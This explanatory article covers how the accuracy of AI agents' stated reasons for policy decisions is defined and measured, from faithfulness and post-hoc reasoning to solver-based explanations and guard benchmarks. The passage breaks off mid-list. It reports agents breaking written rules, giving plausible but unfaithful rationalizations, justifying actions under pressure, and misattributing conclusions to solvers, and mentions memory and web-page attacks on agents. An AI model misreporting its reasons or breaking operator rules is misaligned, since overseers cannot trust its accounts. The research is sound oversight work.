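# The accuracy of AI agents' explanations of their policy decisions, and how it is measured

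## What it means for a stated reason to be accurate

An AI agent is a software system that makes decisions and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, without a person choosing each step. Agents answer customers, change records and write code, and many must follow rules set by their operators. When an agent refuses a request, a customer, an operator or a regulator may ask why. Most current agents run on language models, so their answers are usually fluent and well ordered, whether or not they are accurate. Researchers have several methods for measuring accuracy, and these do not all measure the same thing.

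### A refund agent and two kinds of policy

Consider an agent that handles refunds for a shop. Its operator has given it three rules:

- R1: no refund after 30 days.
- R2: no refund on opened software.
- R3: refunds over $200 need a manager.

A customer asks to return a sealed $80 item 41 days after buying it. The agent refuses and says the reason is that the purchase is more than 30 days old and R1 rules out a refund.

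The three rules are the agent's written policy, a set of rules, in words or in formal language, that the agent should follow. Merhout and Inclezan (2026) use "policy" in this sense in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, for agents whose designers build rules into the decision procedure. In machine learning, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions, regardless of any written rules, and the learned policy is the mapping that a trained agent carries out. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) is about policies of this behavioral kind, where the explainer starts from what the agent does.

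If the refund agent is a language model with R1 to R3 in its instructions, its learned policy is whatever it ends up doing across thousands of customers. That policy can match the written one in most cases and depart from it in the rest. Such departures are not rare. *Don't Make Models Guess* (2026) tested agents on benchmark tasks with written requirements, some of which ordinary program code could have enforced. Without such code, the agents broke those enforceable requirements in every condition, at rates from 20% to 78% of task runs. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are no longer the strongest available, and some of the tasks were adversarial, so a current agent may well do better.

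### Four claims in one answer

The refund agent's short answer contains four claims, and each can be true or false on its own:

- The rule claim: R1 is in the written policy, and the agent reports it correctly.
- The fact claim: the customer bought the item 41 days ago.
- The fit claim: the stated rule and the stated facts together require a refusal.
- The cause claim: that rule and those facts are what produced the refusal.

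The table sets a sound refusal beside four others, each of which breaks a single claim.

| What happened | Rule | Facts | Fit | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item is 41 days old; agent applies R1 and cites it | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Item is 20 days old; agent applies and cites a "14-day limit" | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Item is 14 days old; agent misreads the date as 41 days and cites R1 | holds | fails | holds | holds |
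| Sealed $250 item is 10 days old; agent refuses and cites R3, which only calls for a manager | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Item is 41 days old; agent cites R1, but the customer's angry tone drove the refusal | holds | holds | holds | fails |

The angry-tone case is the hard one. Suppose the agent's learned policy depends heavily on tone, so that it refunds polite customers at 41 days and refuses angry ones at 10. The order record still shows 41 days and R1 sets the limit at 30, so the written policy requires a refusal. Anyone who checks the agent's stated reason against the rules and the record will accept it. But it is false as an account of why the agent refused, and it would badly mislead a manager who used it to predict what the agent will do with the next customer.

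### The NIST definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bases its definition of accuracy on the claim about what caused the output. Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) makes explanation accuracy one of four properties of an explainable system. The other three are that the system gives explanations, that its audience can understand them, and that it stays within the limits of its knowledge. An explanation is accurate if it "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", gives a true account of the system's process, or does both.

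They separate this from decision accuracy, which is only about whether the system's judgment was right. Either can occur without the other. An agent that refuses because it misread 14 days as 41 makes a wrong decision, but it can explain that decision accurately by citing the 41 days it read. The angry-tone agent makes the right decision and explains it inaccurately.

An explanation can meet the NIST definition in two ways, one of which is to describe the system's process accurately. "Process" here covers the procedures, design and workflow behind a system. A refund agent asked why it refused a refund could reply that it looks up the order date, then the seal, then the price. This might describe its workflow correctly without telling the customer why it refused. Anyone who tests against the NIST definition therefore has to say which half they are testing.

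Level of detail also complicates judgments of accuracy. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which would score lower on some metrics because it omits the forecasters' reasons, even though brevity is the right choice there. They therefore allow the metrics to vary with the audience and the purpose.

The same report concludes that humans do not reliably meet the definition either. It reviews psychological research in which people made up reasons for their decisions and even defended choices they had never made. An agent held to the cause claim must therefore meet a standard that a human clerk often could not.

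### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers who study language models usually call the property in the cause claim faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The angry-tone agent's answer is highly plausible but unfaithful.

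They think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings of explanations as a test of faithfulness. People need an explanation because they don't already know how the model decides, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg object on similar grounds to using human-written correct answers, because these bring in what the model should have done. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar warning from the researcher Camburu against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for solving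 the task. In the refund case, the correct argument is R1 plus the date. Matching an answer to that argument checks the rule, facts and fit, but doesn't test the claim about what caused the decision.

An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" a text model's output by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would learn to accept the output when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would never show what the model had relied on.

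Some experimental evidence supports distrusting people's impressions of explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations of varying correctness to predict an AI system's decisions, and also rated the explanations. The ratings tracked how well participants predicted only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among those who predicted well. They were therefore least informative when explanations were flawed, which is when people most need a warning.

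Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Because an explanation simplifies, it will differ from a complicated model's reasoning on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nearly every method will fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They would prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or inputs. The refund agent could easily refuse most late returns whatever the customer's tone, but make exceptions more often for polite customers. Citing R1 would then be partly faithful, more so for a return at 200 days than for one at 41.

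### Whether a good justification is enough

Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason counts in favor of an action and so helps to justify it, while a motivating reason is the one for which somebody acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a finance minister who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but the minister is corrupt, and her motivating reason is that it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

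In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson observed that somebody may have a reason to do a thing, and go on to do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). Likewise, the fit claim can be true while the cause claim is false. The reverse can also happen. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. The supposed infidelity motivates him but does not justify the killing, much as a misread purchase date produces a refusal that R1 does not support. None of this requires an AI agent to have motives in the human sense. For software, the question is which inputs and computations produced the output.

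Some philosophers and lawyers think it is a mistake to search for the real cause of a decision, at least where trust is concerned. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) discuss popular tools that explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its output after the fact. These tools are supposed to reveal motivating reasons, but they argue that the result is a rationalization of one particular case. They also argue that trust does not require understanding. Patients rely on paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, because clinical trials and regulators support its use. Nor does understanding guarantee trust, since people would not trust a fully transparent procedure for allocating organs if it cut a patient's chances for driving a red sports car. Their main analogy is to an appeals court, which reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion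 and does not ordinarily ask what really moved the judge. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

The customer with the 41-day-old item mostly wants to know whether the refusal was right. The shop can determine that by checking the rule, fact and fit claims against its own records, without looking inside the model.

However, Babic and colleagues make some concessions that matter more for AI agents than they allow. They grant that decision makers can produce false justifications, and that a misleading narrative is a worse justification because it misleads. They also grant that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal, but treat this as an extreme exception. Bribery may be exceptional among human judges, but an agent that responds to tone could be improperly influenced in every conversation.

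The sports car example also seems to count against them. People would distrust that procedure only because they know what goes into it. If the sports car clause were secret, each affected patient could receive a respectable medical reason for a low place in the queue. In the refund case, tone is the undisclosed factor, as the sports car clause would be here.

They have a partial reply, because they think justification can cover patterns of outcomes as well as single decisions. If a policy of treating the sickest patients first left Black patients four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment, they would want to know why, and might reconsider the policy. A shop could likewise detect the effect of tone by comparing refusals of angry and polite customers. But the shop would then be investigating what causes the refusals, without help from the agent's stated reasons. Justification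 seems enough for judging one decision, but not for predicting how the agent will treat the next case.

### Reasons written before the action and reasons given afterwards

How much a stated reason can be trusted depends partly on when the agent produces it. *Recon* (2026), which is about modeling human users, distinguishes reasoning, the process that led to an action, from rationalization, an explanation that someone constructs already knowing the action. Many explanations can fit the same action. If a person orders orange juice, "I was thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit, though only the second explains why they didn't order water. Similarly, in the refund case, a language model that is shown the order record and the refusal and asked for a reason can arrive at R1 whether or not R1 influenced the decision.

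Many models now write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes this format, and its title suggests that the written reasoning may not be a record of the decision being made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides evidence for this. Researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning, and they could change the answer by altering the activations.

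A model can even be trained to behave like this. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained on examples in which the prompt contained the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to go with it. The reasoning comes first in the transcript, but the conclusion was fixed before the reasoning began. Reasoning that appears before a conclusion is therefore only weak evidence for the cause claim. It is still some evidence, because text the agent writes before acting could have influenced the action, whereas text written afterward could not have, although it may report the cause correctly.

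Asking for a reason can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared language models' risky choices with and without a request for an explanation. For most of the conversational models, asking for one sentence of explanation moved the choices closer to those of an idealized rational chooser. Asking for a full mathematical rationale often produced less rational choices than asking for one sentence. So when a tester asks the refund agent to explain itself as it decides, the agent may make different decisions than it would if nobody asked.

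An agent's explanations can change with its circumstances even when its actions stay the same. According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents under little pressure tend to explain themselves by citing the constraints they work under. As the pressure to finish a task builds, their explanations remain fluent, but they use them to try to justify whatever they are doing. This can happen even while their actions still comply with the rules, in which case an operator who checked only for violations would miss the change.

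### What a percentage counts

"Explainability accuracy" has no agreed definition. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They report that the field has no standard protocols or consensus on metrics. One reason is that there is no ground truth to score explanations against, since establishing one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. Phillips and colleagues had already cautioned that metrics for explanation accuracy "may not be universal or absolute." *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* argues that researchers should begin by explicitly defining what an explanation is.

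Meanwhile, studies use "accuracy" and "correctness" for quite different things:

- In *Explingo* (2024), a written narrative is accurate if it correctly restates the numbers in an explanation that another tool produced. A narrative could score perfectly while restating a bad explanation.
- In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations*, accuracy means agreement with the true explanation. The researchers knew the truth because they had programmed the agents with simple hand-written policies, and so had access to the agents' goals. This comes close to the cause claim, but few operators of a trained agent are in that position.
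- For *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers read 210 explanations of program code by GPT-5.4 and rated 97.6% and 99.5% of them fully correct. They were judging whether the statements were factually right. The percentages do not bear on what drives any system's decision.
- *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) scores explanations against the rule that determined the labels in the training data, and openly assumes that the model has learned that rule. For the refund agent, this assumption is exactly what is in doubt.

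A single answer can be scored in two ways, and a summary could report either score as "explanation accuracy". *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) uses 260 test incidents whose causes are known because the experimenters injected the faults. Detectors diagnose each incident, and a language model then names a cause. Attribution accuracy is the share of incidents in which the model names the injected cause. Agreement with the detectors is the share in which it names the cause they diagnosed. Suppose the detectors were right 80% of the time. A model that always repeated their diagnosis would score 100% on agreement and 80% on attribution, while a model that always named the true cause would score 80% on agreement and 100% on attribution.

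The refund agent's scores can differ between tests in the same way. Suppose it refuses 100 late returns and cites R1 with the right date every time, but tone decided 30 of the refusals. A check against the rules and order records would give 100%, while a perfect test of the cause claim would give 70%. Readers therefore can't interpret an "explainability accuracy" percentage without knowing which test produced it. Each kind of test in use checks only some of the four claims.

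## Agents that read their reasons off explicit rules

It is easiest to show that a stated reason caused a decision when the agent computes its decisions from its written policy. Such an agent has no separate learned policy that could differ from the rules, and anyone can test a stated reason by changing the problem and rerunning the computation. Merhout and Inclezan produce explanations this way for an agent that schedules a month of shifts for hospital nurses. The agent uses no language model to make its decisions or explain them.

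### Rules with a price

Merhout and Inclezan write the policy in AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, which Gelfond and Lobo published in 2008. An authorization permits or forbids an action under given conditions. An obligation requires the agent to do something or to refrain from it. A rule can be strict, or it can be a default that holds "normally" and gives way to exceptions. A preference settles which of two conflicting defaults wins. If the refund shop made an exception to R1 for faulty goods, its rules might look like this:

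```
d1: normally ¬permitted(refund(X)) if days_since_purchase(X) > 30
d2: normally permitted(refund(X)) if faulty(X)
prefer(d2, d1)
```

A faulty item returned after 41 days meets both conditions, and the third line gives d2 priority. Without that line, the policy would support a refund and a refusal equally well. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) presents a method for finding such ambiguities, as well as contradictions and gaps.

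A translator then turns the AOPL rules into answer set programming (ASP), which states a problem as logical rules and leaves a general-purpose solver to search for solutions. As *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) explains, each rule makes one fact true whenever certain others are, and the solver looks for "answer sets", the collections of facts that solve the problem. Here, each answer set is a complete schedule. An ordinary constraint eliminates every schedule that breaks it, while a weak constraint only adds a penalty. The solver looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty.

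Merhout and Inclezan attach penalties to the AOPL rules and use a weak constraint to keep the penalties low. The agent can therefore break any of these rules by incurring a penalty, even the strict ones, because "strict" only means that a rule has no exceptions. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) lists three ways to incur a penalty: doing something forbidden, omitting something required, or doing something the agent had to refrain from.

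The hospital has twenty such rules. The agent must not understaff a shift, and the penalty for doing so is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses. It should normally make a nurse's two weekly days off consecutive, and the penalty for failing to do so is 3 points. The other eighteen rules record individual nurses' preferences and also carry a 3-point penalty each. A few requirements have no penalty because the program never allows a violation. For example, no shift may be empty, and no nurse may work two shifts on one day.

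These numbers are part of the reason for every decision. A night shift that needs three nurses and gets one adds 5 + 2 = 7 penalty points, and denying three preferences adds 9. If those were the only options, the agent would leave the ward two nurses short at night, which is probably not what the hospital wants. A shift that is one nurse short adds 6 points, the same as two denied preferences, so neither option is better under the policy.

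### Forcing the opposite

Merhout and Inclezan draw on research in psychology and philosophy according to which a "why" question usually contains a hidden "rather than". A contrastive explanation answers it by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Their program does this in five steps:

1. The solver finds a schedule with the lowest penalty it can.
2. The user picks a decision to ask about, using a question template.
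3. The program adds a constraint that forces the opposite decision.
4. The solver searches again under that constraint.
5. The program lists the rules that the new schedule breaks, using a sentence written in advance for each rule.

In the first example, the user asks why a nurse, Zelda, had Saturday, February 3, off. The program forbids that day off and solves again. Weekly days off fall on the same weekdays all month, so Zelda loses all her Saturdays off, and the new schedule breaks the rule that her first day off should be a Saturday. Breaking it carries a 3-point penalty, whereas the original schedule broke no rules. The program reports the broken rule as the reason. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) uses the same technique, enforcing or vetoing a decision, to answer questions about project schedules.

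The answer about Zelda describes the scheduling problem, not the solver's search: taking away her day off makes the schedule worse. This seems better than a record of the search for predicting the agent's decisions, since it would hold for any solver that finds the best schedule. But Zelda might still have had that Saturday off if she had expressed no preference. Without the rule, schedules with and without her Saturday off could both be optimal, and the solver could have returned either.

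The explanation in the second example has weaker support. The user asks why Howard, a nurse with no recorded preferences, did not get the day shift on February 8. With Howard forced onto that shift, the solver produces a schedule in which Yanni, who prefers days, works the night shift. The solver cannot finish searching for a better schedule, so the program uses the latest one after five seconds pass without a new one. It still reports that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which the unfinished search does not prove.

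There might be a schedule with Howard on the day shift that breaks no rules. If so, the accurate answer would be that the solver happened to return one of several equally good schedules. The program adds a note that other schedules may violate different policies, which covers the arbitrary choice of Yanni but not the possibility that everyone's preferences could have been met. Eiter and colleagues found no method designed specifically to explain why a solution is optimal. They point out that the question can be rephrased as why no better solution exists, but answering that requires a completed search or some other proof.

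An agent's plan can depend as much on its priorities as on its rules. Tummala and Inclezan tested a simulated car under the same traffic policy in two modes. In emergency mode the car prioritized time. On one route it took 30 time units and collected 15 penalty points by speeding on every stretch and ignoring a "Do not enter" sign. In non-emergency mode it prioritized avoiding penalties, waited for a stopped school bus, and took 67 time units with no penalties. An explanation that listed only the relevant rules would leave out the mode, which determined the car's choice of plan. Tummala and Inclezan guarantee the best plan for a given mode only if the policy is consistent and unambiguous.

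### What the survey measured

Merhout and Inclezan showed the two explanations to 12 people. Nine said the Zelda explanation made sense, two said it did after rereading, and one said it did not. Nine also said the Howard explanation made sense, and the other three said it did after rereading. On a scale from 1 to 5, 11 people rated their understanding of the Zelda explanation at 4 or 5, and 10 did so for Howard. Eight thought the Zelda explanation contained the right amount of information. Seven thought the same of the Howard explanation, and the other five wanted more. One participant wrote that the explanation should include all the reasons for the decision rather than a note at the bottom.

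These answers measure only how comprehensible the participants said the explanations were, since no question tested what they had understood. With 12 participants, each answer moves a result by more than eight percentage points. More importantly, Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness applies here, since the participants saw a question and an answer but not the solver's search. For example, no participant said the Howard explanation failed to make sense, although its central sentence was unproved. If these explanations are faithful, it is because of how the program generates them, so the evidence for that has to come from checking the program.

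Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, ran such a check on a system that schedules satellite images. To explain why it rejected a request, the system forces the request into the schedule and removes constraints one at a time, keeping only those needed to make the schedule impossible. In a test with three satellites and ten requests, seven requests were impossible to schedule, and their explanations cited 15 constraints in total. All 15 passed the checks, which included removing each one to confirm that the schedule then became possible. Corrections based on the explanations made all seven requests schedulable, and eight runs with different random seeds gave identical reasons.

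Khan compared this with a separate explainer that saw the finished schedule but had no access to the solver. For two of the seven requests, the explainer cited a missing downlink (a chance to send images to the ground) when full storage alone was enough to block them, so paying for another ground station would not have helped. Three other requests were blocked by a combination of storage and downlink, but the explainer named only the downlink.

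The comparison uses only one test case, which Khan built to contain such interactions, and it treats the solver-based explanations as the correct answers. The rival explainer also checked each possible image pass separately and reported only the obstacles to the pass with the fewest. Khan concedes that a stronger explainer would make fewer mistakes of the first kind. Still, the errors show that an explainer can name a real constraint that applies to the case but did not determine the outcome.

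### Putting the result into words

A solver outputs a list of symbols, which has to be turned into sentences. Merhout and Inclezan do this with fixed templates, so the explanations cannot contain made-up rules. They can still overstate the result, because the template prints the same claim about "all possible schedules" whether or not the search finished.

A language model would write more flexibly, and Eiter and colleagues describe early work in which one translates solver results for users. But the stated reason can then again differ from the actual reason for the decision. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a solver's certificate covers the verdict but not the sentence that a model writes from it. The model may not even use the solver. In legal reasoning tests, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models presented conclusions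 such as "contradiction" as if they came from running formal code, when the solver had returned "neutral". An operator can guard against this by taking the verdict and the cited rule directly from the solver's log and using the model only for the text around them.

### Turning prose into formal rules

Everything so far assumes the formal rules match the policy that people wrote. Suppose the refund shop meant 30 days from delivery, but the formal version of R1 counts from purchase. The agent refuses a customer whose parcel took two weeks to arrive, and it cites the formal rule that produced the refusal. The agent is right about what caused the refusal but wrong about the shop's rule. Solving the problem again will not reveal the error, because the solver uses only the formal version. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion about conditions lost in translation,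 and treats getting the formal policy right as a separate job for the people who write it.

Language models now do much of this translation. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) had open-weight models write formal rules from 714 sentences about who may access what. The researchers compared each translation with its sentence without knowing which system had produced it. They found that 95.7% of the translations were faithful and 31 were wrong. Once the rules were compiled into policies, they gave the expected decision on all 390 test requests.

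Checking only the form of a rule misses most errors of meaning. For example, a formal rule that opens a patient's whole record is still well formed even if the original sentence lets the user see only the patient's identifier. When researchers planted such errors, an earlier system's structural tests caught only 9.2% of them. Habib and colleagues therefore added a step that translates each formal rule back into English and uses a language model to check whether the original sentence states it. Together with some simple automatic checks, this step sent 10.5% of the sentences to human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

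The score depends heavily on the scoring method. The same translations exactly matched a human annotator's formal rules for only 30% to 64% of sentences, depending on the dataset, mostly because a sentence can have several correct translations. Using a language model for the final scoring can instead overstate accuracy. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a pipeline for mathematical statements in which one model translated each formal statement back into prose and another judged the match. Accuracy was 97% according to the judge model but 67% in a manual check. Mathematics may well be harder to translate than access rules, but a 30-point gap is a good reason to have people check a sample.

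### How much of a policy can become code

Some rules are too vague to translate. According to *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), ambiguous or context-dependent wording can yield incomplete or incorrect rules. To find out how common the problem is, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examined the written policies of three agent benchmarks and identified which requirements ordinary program code could enforce.

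| Benchmark | Agent | Requirements that code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 (60%) |

The overall figure is 74%, and simple methods such as checking a tool call's inputs were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. The requirements that code could not enforce were rules about tone and manner, bans on making up information, instructions to follow steps in a certain order, and rules that need common sense to interpret.

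The 74% is a poor estimate for company policies in general. Language models wrote the medical policy because that benchmark had none. Excluding that policy raises the share to 59 of 69, or 86%. But only seven of the 80 benchmarks the researchers reviewed had requirements precise enough to verify, so the figure describes unusually clear policies. It also excludes statements that only gave information or that the agent's behavior could not fulfill.

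Rewriting a vague rule can make it enforceable but less accurate. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. The researchers suggest that code could block compensation until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The agent could then refuse a customer who had asked for "some money back" and give a perfectly faithful reason for the refusal, even though the original policy would not support that reason.

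Automatic translation can also make a policy too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), who work for a company that develops such tools, translated the 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. They replayed earlier runs on ordinary tasks in which hand-written checks had already been in force. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. They attribute this to broader coverage of the policy, which may be right, but they did not measure whether the agent could still do its work, and rules that blocked nearly every change would score just as well.

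Code checks give an agent built on a language model some reasons it can read off directly. When a check blocks an action, it can return a message naming the requirement, and that message is the true reason for the block. GuardAgent similarly takes its reasons from executed code. However, a check only runs when the agent tries to act. If the shop put R1 into code and the refund agent turned away an angry customer on day 10 without attempting a refund, no check would run, and the only account of the refusal would be the one the language model wrote. Among 49 replayed runs with manipulative users, Mondl and colleagues found five in which the agent refused before making any tool call. Those refusals may all have been correct, but the rule engine had no record of why they happened.

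## Checking the cited rules against an answer key

When a language model makes a decision and also writes the reason for it, there is no solver log or code check to consult. Researchers most often test such a reason by comparing the rules the system cites with an answer key, a list made in advance of the rules each test case breaks. Most of the systems they test this way are guards, which read another agent's actions, decide whether they break a written policy, and name the broken rules. A program can do the scoring, which probably explains much of the method's popularity.

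### Four ways to score a list of rules

Suppose a customer wants to return an $80 piece of opened software 41 days after buying it. A refund would break R1, the 30-day limit, and R2, the ban on refunding opened software, but not R3, which covers refunds over $200. The answer key for this case is therefore R1 and R2. If G is the set of rules in the key and P is the set the agent cites, the usual scores are:

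- Recall, |P ∩ G| / |G|: the share of the key's rules that the agent cites.
- Precision, |P ∩ G| / |P|: the share of the cited rules that are in the key.
- F1, 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|): a combination that is high only when recall and precision are both high.
- Exact match: 1 if P and G are identical, and 0 otherwise.

| Rules cited | Recall | Precision | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 50% | 100% | 67% | no |
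| R1, R2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| R1, R2, R3 | 100% | 67% | 80% | no |
| R3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | no |

Recall means little on its own, because a system that cites every rule in the policy always gets 100%. A system can also raise its precision by citing only the rule it is surest of.

A guard's exact-match score can be much lower than its recall when cases break several rules. Suppose each case breaks six rules, and a guard finds 90% of them and never cites a wrong one. If its misses are independent, it finds all six in about 53% of cases (0.9⁶). If they aren't, the exact-match score can be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It is 90% if the guard misses all six rules in one case out of ten and none in the others, and 40% if it never misses more than one rule per case, because the misses are then spread over 60% of cases.

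Cases that break no rule can also inflate exact match. When a guard correctly reports no violation, its empty list of cited rules matches the empty answer key, so it gets full credit without naming a rule. If half the cases are compliant, a guard that never flags anything scores 50%.

### GuardAgent and "explanation accuracy"

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, report a score called explanation accuracy, which covers only the cases that a guard should deny. A case counts as correct if the guard denies it and gives reasons that include everything in the answer key. This is stricter than average recall because a single omission makes the whole case wrong. But as worded, the definition doesn't penalize citing extra rules, and Xiang and colleagues describe the score as a measure of recall. A guard that denied every request and cited every rule would get 100%, although it would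 make the right decision only about half the time on their two benchmarks.

GuardAgent checks another agent's actions by writing code. It receives the written policy, the user's request and a log of what the other agent did. A language model uses a few worked examples to draft a plan, then turns the plan into a short Python program that compares the agent's action with the policy. Running the program produces both the verdict and the list of broken rules.

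The first benchmark, EICU-AC, contains 316 questions about intensive-care records. Each comes from a physician, a nurse or an administrator, and the guard should deny it if the answer requires data that the user's role may not see. Xiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT which data each role should see and had hospital experts verify the suggestions. Where ChatGPT suggested "limited access", they gave administrators full access and physicians and nurses none, so that there would be enough requests to deny. This policy is odd for a hospital, but that doesn't invalidate the test, because the guard receives the same permissions as its policy. They then found which columns each question needed by reading code that had answered it correctly. They compared these with the permitted columns to produce the answer key, which lists the forbidden databases and columns for each question.

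The second benchmark, Mind2Web-SC, has 200 web tasks with invented user profiles and six rules, such as that users must have a driver's license to rent a car. Xiang and colleagues labeled these cases by hand.

The table gives results with GPT-4 as the underlying model. In the rows marked "agent itself", the acting agent has the policy in its instructions and must explain its own refusals. The "prompted guard" is a separate GPT-4 that reasons in text and writes no code.

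| Benchmark | System | Decision accuracy | Violations caught | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EICU-AC | Agent itself | 81.0% | 90.7% | 50.0% |
| EICU-AC | Prompted guard | 97.5% | 100% | 67.9% |
| EICU-AC | GuardAgent | 98.7% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Mind2Web-SC | Agent itself | 77.5% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web-SC | Prompted guard | 82.5% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Mind2Web-SC | GuardAgent | 90.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

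On EICU-AC, the prompted guard denied all 162 requests it should have denied but gave a complete list of reasons for only 110. One difficulty was that different databases have columns with the same name. An administrator may read the patient-stay identifier in one database but not in another, and the prompted guard failed to list the forbidden copy. GuardAgent avoids this mistake because its code keeps each database's columns separate.

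The ten-point gap between GuardAgent's 90.0% decision accuracy and 80.0% explanation accuracy on Mind2Web-SC has a different cause. GuardAgent correctly allowed all 100 permitted tasks and denied 80 of the 100 forbidden ones, so 180 of its 200 decisions were correct. Explanation accuracy counts only the forbidden tasks, and GuardAgent named the right rule for all 80 that it denied, so the 20 failures were all missed violations rather than wrong explanations. Naming the rule was also fairly easy here, since the violations across the six rules add up to exactly 100, or about one per forbidden task.

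Explanation accuracy can exceed decision accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues removed GuardAgent's ready-made functions and its examples of guard code, it scored 90.8% for decisions and 96.1% for explanations on EICU-AC. Most of its errors must have been on permitted requests, which don't count toward the explanation score.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are more useful for understanding the definition than for judging current systems.

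### Two more figures near 90%

Chen, Kang and Li (2025) report in *ShieldAgent* that their guard has "a high recall of 90.1%". This is rule recall, averaged over the rules in the policy. They tested the guard on recorded sessions of a web agent, which they had attacked in two ways to make it break chosen policies. Human annotators then reviewed the verdict and the list of broken policies for each session. Average rule recall was 87.5% for attacks on the agent's memory and 92.7% for attacks through the web page, and 90.1% is the mean of the two.

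Decision accuracy was 90.4% and 91.7% for the same two attacks, close to the recall figures, but it is measured over sessions rather than rules. Chen and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 4.8%, the share of safe sessions that the guard flagged as unsafe. They don't report precision for the cited rules, so readers can't tell how many rules the guard cited wrongly.

One comparison system gave GPT-4o the whole policy and asked for a verdict and any broken rules. It judged 73% to 76% of sessions correctly but found only 31.5% of the broken rules. Another asked GPT-4o about each rule separately, which raised the share of broken rules it found to between 69% and 75%. But it also flagged 15% to 18% of the safe sessions, up from about 7%.

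A figure near 90% can also be a precision, the share of citations that are correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used a language model to check 5,140 numbered legal provisions cited by 15 models. By this check, 90.3% of GPT-5.4's citations were correct, compared with 53.2% for all the models together. Nearly all the errors were real provisions that did not support the claim, and only 1.6% of the citations were to provisions that don't exist. Precision doesn't count omissions, so a model that cited one correct provision and left out three others would score 100%. ShieldAgent's 90.1%, by contrast, counts omissions but not wrong citations.

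### SafePyramid

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, published a much harder test in June 2026. It has 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, each paired with three written policies of increasing difficulty. The system under test must list every rule that the conversation breaks. There are four types of rule:

- Decisive rules, for which the conversation contains enough evidence to settle whether the chatbot broke them.
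- Distractor rules, which concern the same topic but which nothing in the conversation triggers.
- Exception rules, which waive another rule in some circumstances and may set a condition of their own. A shop might waive R1 for faulty goods, provided the agent asks for a photo of the fault.
- Conditional rules, which add a requirement in some circumstances. A shop might require a manager for any refund to a customer who has already returned three items that month.

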